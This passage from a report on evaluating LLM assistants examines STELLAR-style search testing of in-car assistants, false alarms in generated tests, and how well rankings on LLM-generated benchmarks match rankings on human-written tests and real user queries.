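The first is an archive of past failures. A failing request enters the archive if its embedding is far enough from those already there. Each new request gets a third score, its distance from the nearest archived failure, and the search tries to raise this score while lowering the other two. When choosing which requests to keep, it first favours those that no other request beats on all three scores. A request whose reply barely fails can therefore survive if it is unlike any earlier failure.

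The second change is repopulation, in which the program replaces some of the worst-scoring combinations with new random ones each round. A variant called STELLAR-DS draws several candidates for each replacement and keeps the one farthest from the archive. This applies the principle of adaptive random testing to new requests instead of an existing pool.

### Which outputs the features can check

For a restaurant request, the program compares the features it chose, such as "Italian" and "4", with the venue's record. For car control, the features describe the state the car should be in after the request, for example with the fog lights on and the front left seat heating on low. The program compares that state with the actual one and checks that nothing else has changed.

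The comparison's accuracy depends on its formula. For ratings, Sorokin and colleagues measure the distance between the requested and actual values. As published, this formula seems to penalize a restaurant rated 4.5 when the driver asked for at least 4.

GPT-4o-mini grades the quality of the spoken reply, which the features can't capture, with weights of 0.55 for relevance, 0.30 for brevity and 0.15 for offering a next step. Sorokin and colleagues derived these weights from 300 ratings by ten BMW employees. If the middle grade is worth half, a fully relevant reply that is somewhat wordy and offers no next step scores 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70, below the threshold of 0.75. The assistant can therefore be reported as failing even when it finds the right restaurant. The judge is also less reliable than the comparison of records, with an F1 score of 0.71 against human verdicts.

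LLM judges do better on factual conditions. *Benchmarking Contextual Understanding for In-Car Conversational Systems* (Habicht, Sorokin et al., 2025) tested 13 models as judges of 600 restaurant recommendations, some with planted faults. In one, at 20:35 the assistant recommends a French restaurant that had closed at 20:00. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached an F1 score of 0.99 and cost $0.002 per recommendation. A judge like this could replace the program when an assistant replies only in prose.

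Both kinds of check can raise a false alarm if the generator drops a condition. If it leaves out the rating, the assistant may reasonably recommend a 3-star place, but the program still requires 4 stars. The generator could easily drop a condition because it has to fit up to 13 features into 12 words, and some perturbations delete words on purpose.

Two experts reviewed 50 navigation requests and on average found 93.5% of them valid. For car control, the figure was 96%. Even at these rates, invalid sentences can outnumber real failures. With GPT-4o in the open-source navigation assistant, random testing found about 22 failures per run. A typical run has about 900 tests, so a 6.5% invalid rate would mean about 58 invalid sentences. If four in ten of those caused a false alarm, they could account for all 22 failures.

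Some published failures from BMW's car-control prototype look like faulty tests:

- One request was "Turn the headlights and the reading light in front left and rear left". The program expected the lights to go on, and the assistant left them off. The sentence doesn't include the word "on".
- In another, the driver asked the assistant to "drop the temperature 25 degrees". The assistant asked whether to set it to 25°C, and this counted as an unnecessary question.
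- As an example of unrequested actions, the assistant closed the windows and switched off the headlights, although the request mentioned neither. A second example has the same request and the same reply, but there the driver goes on to complain that the windows are open and the headlights "blaring". The first example looks like the second with its ending cut off. If so, the assistant had understood a hint.

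A BMW expert with seven years of experience judged all the failure types realistic, but this doesn't show that each reported failure was the assistant's fault. STELLAR's search, like ProbeLLM's, returns to whatever causes false alarms, though STELLAR-D's archive should limit this because it lowers the value of requests that resemble past failures.

### More failures or more kinds of failure

Sorokin and colleagues compared the methods on five systems with eight LLMs, in 18 configurations. One system was a plain LLM given harmful requests. The others were two navigation assistants and two car-control assistants, with one of each kind open source and the other from BMW. Each method ran six times per configuration, for two hours each time. They report over a million tests, but the design implies 576 runs, and at about 900 tests per run the total would be roughly half a million.

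The table shows the average number of failures per run and the coverage, which is the share of failure clusters that each method reached. Each cluster groups similar texts from the pooled failures of all methods.

| System | Failures: STELLAR | Failures: STELLAR-DS | Failures: random | Coverage: STELLAR | Coverage: STELLAR-DS | Coverage: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs, harmful requests | 207 | 120 | 77 | 50% | 58% | 65% |
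| Navigation, open source | 136 | 91 | 50 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 | 147 | 125 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| Car control, open source | 90 | 50 | 25 | 47% | 50% | 54% |

(The failure counts are averages of the published figures for each model.)

On the fifth system, BMW's car control, the search hardly helped. STELLAR-DS found 147 failures and random testing found 144, and both reached 96% coverage. Sorokin and colleagues found no significant difference between STELLAR and its diversified versions on this system.

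The STELLAR paper reports in its abstract that diversified search detects fewer failures than plain STELLAR, but in its conclusion that the numbers are comparable. The published counts support the abstract. On the four systems in the table, STELLAR found more failures than STELLAR-D and STELLAR-DS in all 15 configurations, and STELLAR-DS found on average 25–45% fewer than STELLAR, depending on the system. The paper describes the differences for harmful requests as not statistically relevant, which is hard to reconcile with its figures for GPT-4o, where STELLAR averaged 216 failures (± 17) and STELLAR-D 96 (± 9).

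STELLAR-D and STELLAR-DS find fewer failures than STELLAR in exchange for a modest gain in variety. Average coverage over the five systems was 72% for STELLAR, 77% for STELLAR-D and 78% for STELLAR-DS. Random testing also reached 78%, so STELLAR-DS matched its variety while finding more failures, about twice as many on the open-source car control system and about a fifth more on BMW's navigation system.

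Covering groups of four values did about as well as random testing on most systems. On the open-source car control, it found 57 failures per run, more than either diversified version, but its coverage was only 28%. ASTRAL, which could run only on the harmful requests, found 82 failures with 48% coverage. This was close to the number random testing found, but the failures were much less varied.

Sorokin and colleagues compared coverage on equal numbers of failures. For each configuration, they took the number found by the least successful method and sampled that many failures from each of the others. This is a fair way to compare how varied a small sample of each method's failures is, but it doesn't measure how many kinds of failure each method found in two hours. STELLAR might do better on that measure because it found more failures.

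The first STELLAR study offers some evidence, since it didn't equalise the number of failures. Averaged over six LLMs, STELLAR covered 86% of the clusters of harmful requests and random testing covered 92%, although STELLAR found more failures on every model. On GPT-5, the hardest model to break, STELLAR covered 98% and random testing 96%. So STELLAR's failures do concentrate on a few weak spots, but this seems to matter less when failures are rare.

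For BMW's navigation system, the first study also grouped failures by the assistant's replies and identified nine types. The same expert, or one with the same experience, had not seen two of them in earlier testing. In one, a garbled word made the assistant misread the kind of place requested, and in the other, it told the driver to apply the filter "payment:card". Finding these two new types is probably more useful to a developer than finding another hundred wrong ratings. In another of the nine types, the request "Schau me please a bar", with a German word that sounds like "show", led the assistant to answer in German.

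These counts don't estimate how often the assistant fails real drivers. STELLAR searches for requests that the assistant fails on, and even random testing samples slangy and formal requests in proportions the tester set.

### Comparisons on the same budget

No published study seems to have compared text mutation with metamorphic relations against model-based generation on the same system with the same budget. Cho and colleagues compared their relations with reference answers on the same inputs, but used no generated inputs. Sorokin and colleagues discuss two metamorphic tools, METAL and MORTAR, but didn't run them, and point out that both need an existing dataset of seed inputs. That makes a fair comparison difficult, because the budget has to include the work of collecting those inputs.

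The closest example is a contest described in *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026), in which four tools tested assistants that answer questions about a car's manual. The tools looked for questions that the assistant answered without a relevant safety warning, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether one was missing. Each tool had two hours per run. The organisers ran the tools on two assistants, each with two manuals and two LLMs, and added a baseline in which an LLM wrote questions about randomly chosen warnings.

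| Tool | How it makes questions | Warnings missed at least once | Tests that failed | Failure clusters covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Favours unexplored warnings, then adds fillers or deletes words | 54% | 43% | 83% |
| Warnless | LLM, returning more often to warnings that caused failures | 42% | 43% | 81% |
| Exida | LLM invents a situation, then an intention, then a question | 36% | 57% | 79% |
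| CRISP | Combines set phrases with risky conditions such as icy roads | 38% | 28% | 67% |
| Random baseline | LLM, random warnings | 41% | 28% | 85% |

(The figures are averages over the eight settings.)

ATLAS had the highest combined score. It is the only tool described as using word-level edits, as text mutation does, but its method of choosing warnings may explain the result better, since its largest lead was in the number of different warnings it found missing from replies. The contest didn't test the two parts separately. ATLAS doesn't compare two outputs, because the manual already specifies which warning belongs in the reply.

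The random baseline reached slightly more failure clusters than any of the tools, which agrees with the STELLAR-D results. Exida's high failure rate calls for some caution. One of its questions, meant to elicit a warning about fitting a child seat, asks whether the driver can pull over to check the seat on the way to the airport in freezing weather. People could disagree about whether the reply must include the warning.

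A grid of single requests can't expose failures that only appear over several turns of a conversation. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (Negi, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to play the driver. In the paper's example, the driver asks for a route to Marienplatz in Munich without toll roads and then asks to avoid motorways too. The assistant forgets what the driver said earlier and keeps suggesting the A9 motorway.

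A second component steers the simulated driver with five strategies, each meant to provoke one kind of failure, such as changing the subject and coming back to it. When a strategy succeeds, the program drops it and tries the others. Negi and colleagues compared this with an unguided simulated driver in four-hour runs on an industrial assistant with six LLMs. Conversations failed 82.7% of the time with the guided driver and 19.2% with the unguided one. Each guided conversation also exposed 2.96 times as many different kinds of failure.

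Much of the difference comes from the design. The guided driver makes harder demands, including plans with at least three stops and tight deadlines, and some of its conversations run to ten turns instead of eight. Dropping each strategy once it has worked also raises the number of failure types per conversation. But the guided runs produced more than twice as many distinct failing conversations in the same time, which is the more useful result for a tester with four hours.

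## Whether generated tests agree with human-written ones

Suppose an in-car assistant passes 92% of the test requests that an LLM wrote. A team that wants to know how often the assistant works for drivers needs this pass rate to match the rate on drivers' own requests. A team choosing between two assistants only needs the one that does better on generated requests to also do better on drivers' requests. A generated test set can therefore be good enough for choosing between assistants even if it is useless for estimating how often they work for drivers.

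Researchers check both by running the same systems on a human-written set and a generated one, then comparing the two lists of scores.

### Scores and order

Here are invented scores for four assistants on a human-written set and three generated ones:

| | Human-written | Generated set 1 | Generated set 2 | Generated set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 60 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Assistant B | 70 | 85 | 97 | 98 |
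| Assistant C | 80 | 90 | 98 | 97 |
| Assistant D | 90 | 95 | 99 | 99 |
| Pearson correlation with the human-written set | | 1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Spearman correlation | | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Kendall correlation | | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores (x, y) follow a rising straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks instead of the scores. The Kendall correlation counts pairs of systems. If C pairs come in the same order on both sets and D pairs in the opposite order, then τ = (C − D)/(C + D). In set 3 only B and C have changed places, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. All three run from −1 to 1.

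Set 1 gets a perfect 1 on all three correlations, although its scores are 12.5 points too high on average. Correlation doesn't measure whether the scores themselves are right, so a tester also has to look at the average gap.

The assistants rank in the same order on set 2, but three of them score within two points of each other. With 200 requests per assistant, each of these scores has a standard error of about one point, so a new batch of equally easy requests could easily give results like those on set 3.

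### Valid questions that are too easy

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to remake two sets of questions about Wikipedia passages. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negation implies, and DROP tests counting, comparing and arithmetic. The model did badly with the instructions written for the original crowd workers, so they rewrote the prompts over several rounds. One of the researchers then judged 73% of the new CondaQA questions and 89% of the new DROP questions valid. The new questions cost a fraction of what the originals did.

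Sixteen language-technology researchers then compared about 30 pairs of generated and original questions for each dataset. They judged the generated questions valid slightly more often (65% versus 58% for CondaQA, 81% versus 78% for DROP).

To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues kept only the valid questions, collected answers from people, and dropped any question on which fewer than two of three people agreed. Five models then took both versions:

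| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |

(CondaQA scores are the percentage of correct answers. DROP scores measure word overlap with the reference answer.)

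On DROP, every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, and the models' ranking did not change. On CondaQA the average gain was only about 7 points, but GPT-4o went from last place to first, and the Kendall correlation between the two rankings works out at −0.2. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated sets can't replace human-written ones even for comparing models, but that seems too strong. The published percentages suggest that the generated CondaQA set had about 60 questions, in which case about five questions separate the best model from the worst, and chance could have produced the new ranking. There is much better evidence that the generated questions were easier, which checking them for validity did not reveal.

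*Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) tested 13 LLMs as question generators. Each LLM wrote questions from the passages of 12 public question sets, and the paper compared how models scored on these questions and on lightly edited versions of the human-written ones. With multiple-choice questions pooled from five of the generators, the Pearson correlation between accuracies on the two sets was 0.743, and the Spearman correlation between model rankings was 0.907. With questions from GPT-4.1 mini alone, nearly every model scored close to 100%, and the Pearson correlation fell to 0.276, though the Spearman correlation was still 0.753.

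The Pearson figure compares every combination of model and dataset, while the Spearman figure compares models after averaging over the datasets, which removes much of the noise. The two figures therefore don't prove that models' ranking is preserved better than their scores. The ranking was also less robust for open-ended questions, where the pool's Spearman correlation was 0.61.

A stronger model isn't necessarily a better generator. Model rankings based on questions written by the small Llama 3.1 8B matched the rankings from human-written questions more closely (0.89) than those based on GPT-4.1's questions did (0.80). Zheng and colleagues' BenchBench study found a Spearman correlation of only about 0.37 between how well models answer questions and how well they design them.

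Generated questions can be easy because they contain too much help. Majurski and Matuszek found that the generators that wrote the longest questions tended to inflate scores the most, and they suspect that the extra detail points the model towards the answer. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) measured a similar effect in 62,899 model-written documents for testing library software on tasks such as sorting by subject. The name of the correct subject class appeared in 23.4% of these documents, compared with 9.0% of passages from Project Gutenberg, a collection of published books. Deleting the words that gave away a document's labels lowered scores by 3.4 points on the generated documents and 1.2 on the books, but barely changed how the models ranked.

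The ranking of 21 models on SHELF was fairly similar to their ranking on natural text, with a correlation of 0.870 for the Gutenberg passages and 0.765 for library catalogue records. Their scores were not similar, and Bommarito warns against using SHELF scores to predict accuracy on a real catalogue.

### When the order survives

Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, ranked RAG systems using human-written questions from two public datasets and two from the software company Pega. They then ranked the systems again using 100 questions that GPT-4o generated from each dataset's documents. When the systems used the same LLM and differed only in retrieval, such as whether they passed on one, five or ten passages, the two rankings mostly agreed. The average Kendall correlation was 0.84 when answers were scored with BLEU, which measures word overlap,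 and 0.67 with two other measures. When the systems used the same retrieval but five different LLMs, agreement was low for many combinations of dataset and measure, and negative for some.

These correlations rest on very few systems. Four retrieval settings make only six pairs, so reversing one pair lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.67. The settings were also easy to rank, because systems that received more passages generally did better on both sets. The comparison set is partly machine-written, since experts produced the reference answers for the two Pega sets by editing replies from the company's own chatbot. These answers may suit some LLMs' styles better than others, so the generated questions may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

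Still, the generated questions differed from the human-written ones. One human-written question, about the number of state parks in Virginia, has different answers for different years. One generated question is about which award Ethan Peck won at a film festival in 2009. A single passage usually answers a question like that, so the generated questions made retrieving one passage look sufficient when it often wasn't.

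In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five LLM agents the harder task of building cheap substitutes for two expensive benchmarks, one about fixing bugs in real software and one about command-line work. Each agent had 16 hours, saw the true scores of seven models, and could revise its questions and grading until the rankings matched. The researchers then ran ten models, including three that the agent had not seen, on each finished substitute.

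The ten substitutes put between 40.5% and 68.9% of pairs in the correct order, averaging about 53%, while guessing gives 50%. The best had a Kendall correlation of only about 0.38. Accurate scores didn't guarantee the right order. One substitute came within 3 points of the true scores on average but ordered only 43% of the pairs correctly.

Part of the difficulty is that short questions had to stand in for long tasks. The ten models were also all recent and strong, while Majurski and Matuszek compared models of very different sizes. Almost any sensible test will rank a very weak system below a very strong one, but a team choosing between two good LLMs for its assistant has a harder comparison to make.

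### Advantages for systems that resemble the generator

The ranking can also go wrong because the generator makes the test easier for systems like itself. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) studied this for search engines in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*. A search test consists of queries and relevance labels, which record how well each document answers each query. Their data came from a public competition in 2023 and had 51 real queries, plus 18 queries written by GPT-4 and 13 by the older model T5. Both people and GPT-4 labelled the results.

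Search systems of all kinds tended to score higher on generated queries. GPT-4's labels were also more lenient, mainly because it often marked passages as related that people had marked irrelevant. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that these tests overrate systems that use LLMs, especially when an LLM supplies the labels.

The regression suggests that most of the inflation applies to all systems. GPT-4's labels raised the baseline estimate by 0.069 on one measure of ranking quality and 0.207 on another, both of which run from 0 to 1. Systems built on GPT gained a further 0.032 on the first measure, with no reliable gain on the second. Systems that combined GPT and T5 lost 0.027 on the first. GPT-4's labels and human labels ranked the systems in moderately to strongly similar orders. All of these results come from a single collection.

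In machine translation the favouritism was strong enough to change the winner. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three LLMs each write texts to translate and grade the translations. The table shows each translator's average rank, where 1 is best, over four languages translated into English (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo):

| Translator | Test by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Test by GPT-4.1 | Test by Claude Opus 4 |
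|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model ranked first on its own test. Xu and colleagues measure this self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests, so a negative value means the model does better on its own test. For Claude, it is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 = −0.55.

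Replacing the LLM graders with an independent translation metric separated the effect of the texts from that of the grading. The self-bias shrank from −0.26 to −0.12 for Gemini, from −0.29 to −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.55 to −0.09 for Claude. So GPT-4.1's self-bias came mostly from the texts, and Claude's mostly from the grading.

The texts gave an advantage to the model that wrote them because the models write these languages poorly and fall into repetitive patterns of their own. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts kept repeating the same phrases, and a model translates its own broken text better than the other models do. Keeping only the 50 most varied texts out of 200 reduced the bias for all three models. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, the self-bias stayed within 0.15 of zero. The bias is therefore less of a concern when testing an assistant in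 English than in a language with little training data.

*DevBench* (2026) had models from three families write 684 candidate programming tests each, and reports no significant advantage for systems from the generator's family. For agents that use outside software tools, *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) reports an average advantage of only 0.5 points, but the effect varied widely between models. GLM-5.1 scored 71.9 on tasks written by its own family and 46.4 on the rest, while MiniMax-M3 scored 19 points lower on its own family's tasks than on the rest.

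Easier tasks could explain some of these differences, as they could the family gaps in BenchBench. A tester can find out by checking how other models do on the same tasks. A simpler precaution is to leave out each system's own-family tasks when ranking it. This lowers GLM-5.1's overall score from 50.3 to 46.4 and puts it level with the model in third place.

### Requests that real users don't write

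Human-written tests can come from two very different groups, crowd workers and real users. Gill and colleagues' comparison questions came from crowd workers whose job was to write hard questions, and on CondaQA these were longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. Real users tend to write shorter inputs than a generator does.

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compares 1,851 generated questions for a Polish university's chatbot with 322 that students submitted in a survey. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words (such as "What administrative conditions must a student meet…"), and the students' questions averaged 6.8 (such as "Timetable?"). The next table shows how often the page with the answer was among the first five search results. Dense search compares embeddings, and hybrid search adds keyword matching.

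| Search method | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ChromaDB database | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Dense, Qdrant database | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, Qdrant database | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

A team with only the generated questions would choose hybrid search, which is eight times slower than the fastest option and no better on the students' questions. Kucia and Gawlik say that the ranking inverts on the students' questions, but it is fairer to say that hybrid search's advantage disappears. Only 165 of those questions had a page to find, so the difference between 52.7% and 54.5% is three questions.

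The students' questions were also much more alike. A quarter of those 165 needed the academic calendar, and a program that always returned the same five popular pages would score 54.5%, as much as the best search method. The other 157 questions had no single page with the answer, often because they concerned live or personal information. The generator worked from existing pages and wrote no such questions, so its test could not show whether the chatbot admits that it doesn't know. (Survey answers may be terser than real chats, and the 322 questions came from only 89 students.)

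Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, used real search logs from the Danish National Encyclopedia. Keyword matching raised the share of short real queries for which the system found any source from 62.6% to 72.2%, so the Polish result doesn't hold for short queries in general. The paper's main finding is that over 90% of generated queries seem to need an LLM's help with the search, compared with only 27.8% of real ones. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which hybrid search found nothing. By that measure, the published coverage implies a figure of about 40% for one of the generated sets. The two headline figures therefore don't seem to measure the same thing, and the true gap is probably smaller.

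LLMs that play the user in longer conversations also behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent's success rate on online-shopping tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which LLM played the customer. Compared with real participants, simulated customers made the agent look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

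### Reading a score on generated requests

If the assistant passes 92% of its generated requests, that rate measures how well it handles what this generator writes, as graded by this oracle. The team can't infer from it that 8% of drivers' requests will fail. They also can't subtract a standard correction, because the gaps above range from less than one point (Llama on CondaQA) to 37 points (hybrid search at the Polish university).

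A failure that a person has confirmed is a real fault, even if drivers rarely phrase requests that way. As with violation rates, comparing versions of one assistant on the same requests is safer than comparing different assistants. A two-point difference between assistants built on different LLMs means little, and even less if the higher-scoring assistant's LLM is from the same family as the one that wrote the requests.

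Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real queries before launch. If 80 out of 100 pass, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points. A sample of that size is enough to reveal a 30-point gap between real and generated requests, but not to choose between two assistants whose pass rates are 3 points apart.

Real requests can also help improve the generated ones, for example by showing which topics drivers ask about most. Matching topics alone is unlikely to be enough, because in the Polish study the gap remained in six of the seven largest topics. Shortening the requests may not be enough either. Hussain and Nielbo had an LLM rewrite generated queries as short keyword phrases, but these still used a richer vocabulary than real ones. In the most resource-intensive search method, an LLM first drafts a hypothetical answer to search with. On the rewritten queries, this method found sources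 for 32.9 percentage points more queries than hybrid search did, compared with 14.2 points on real queries.
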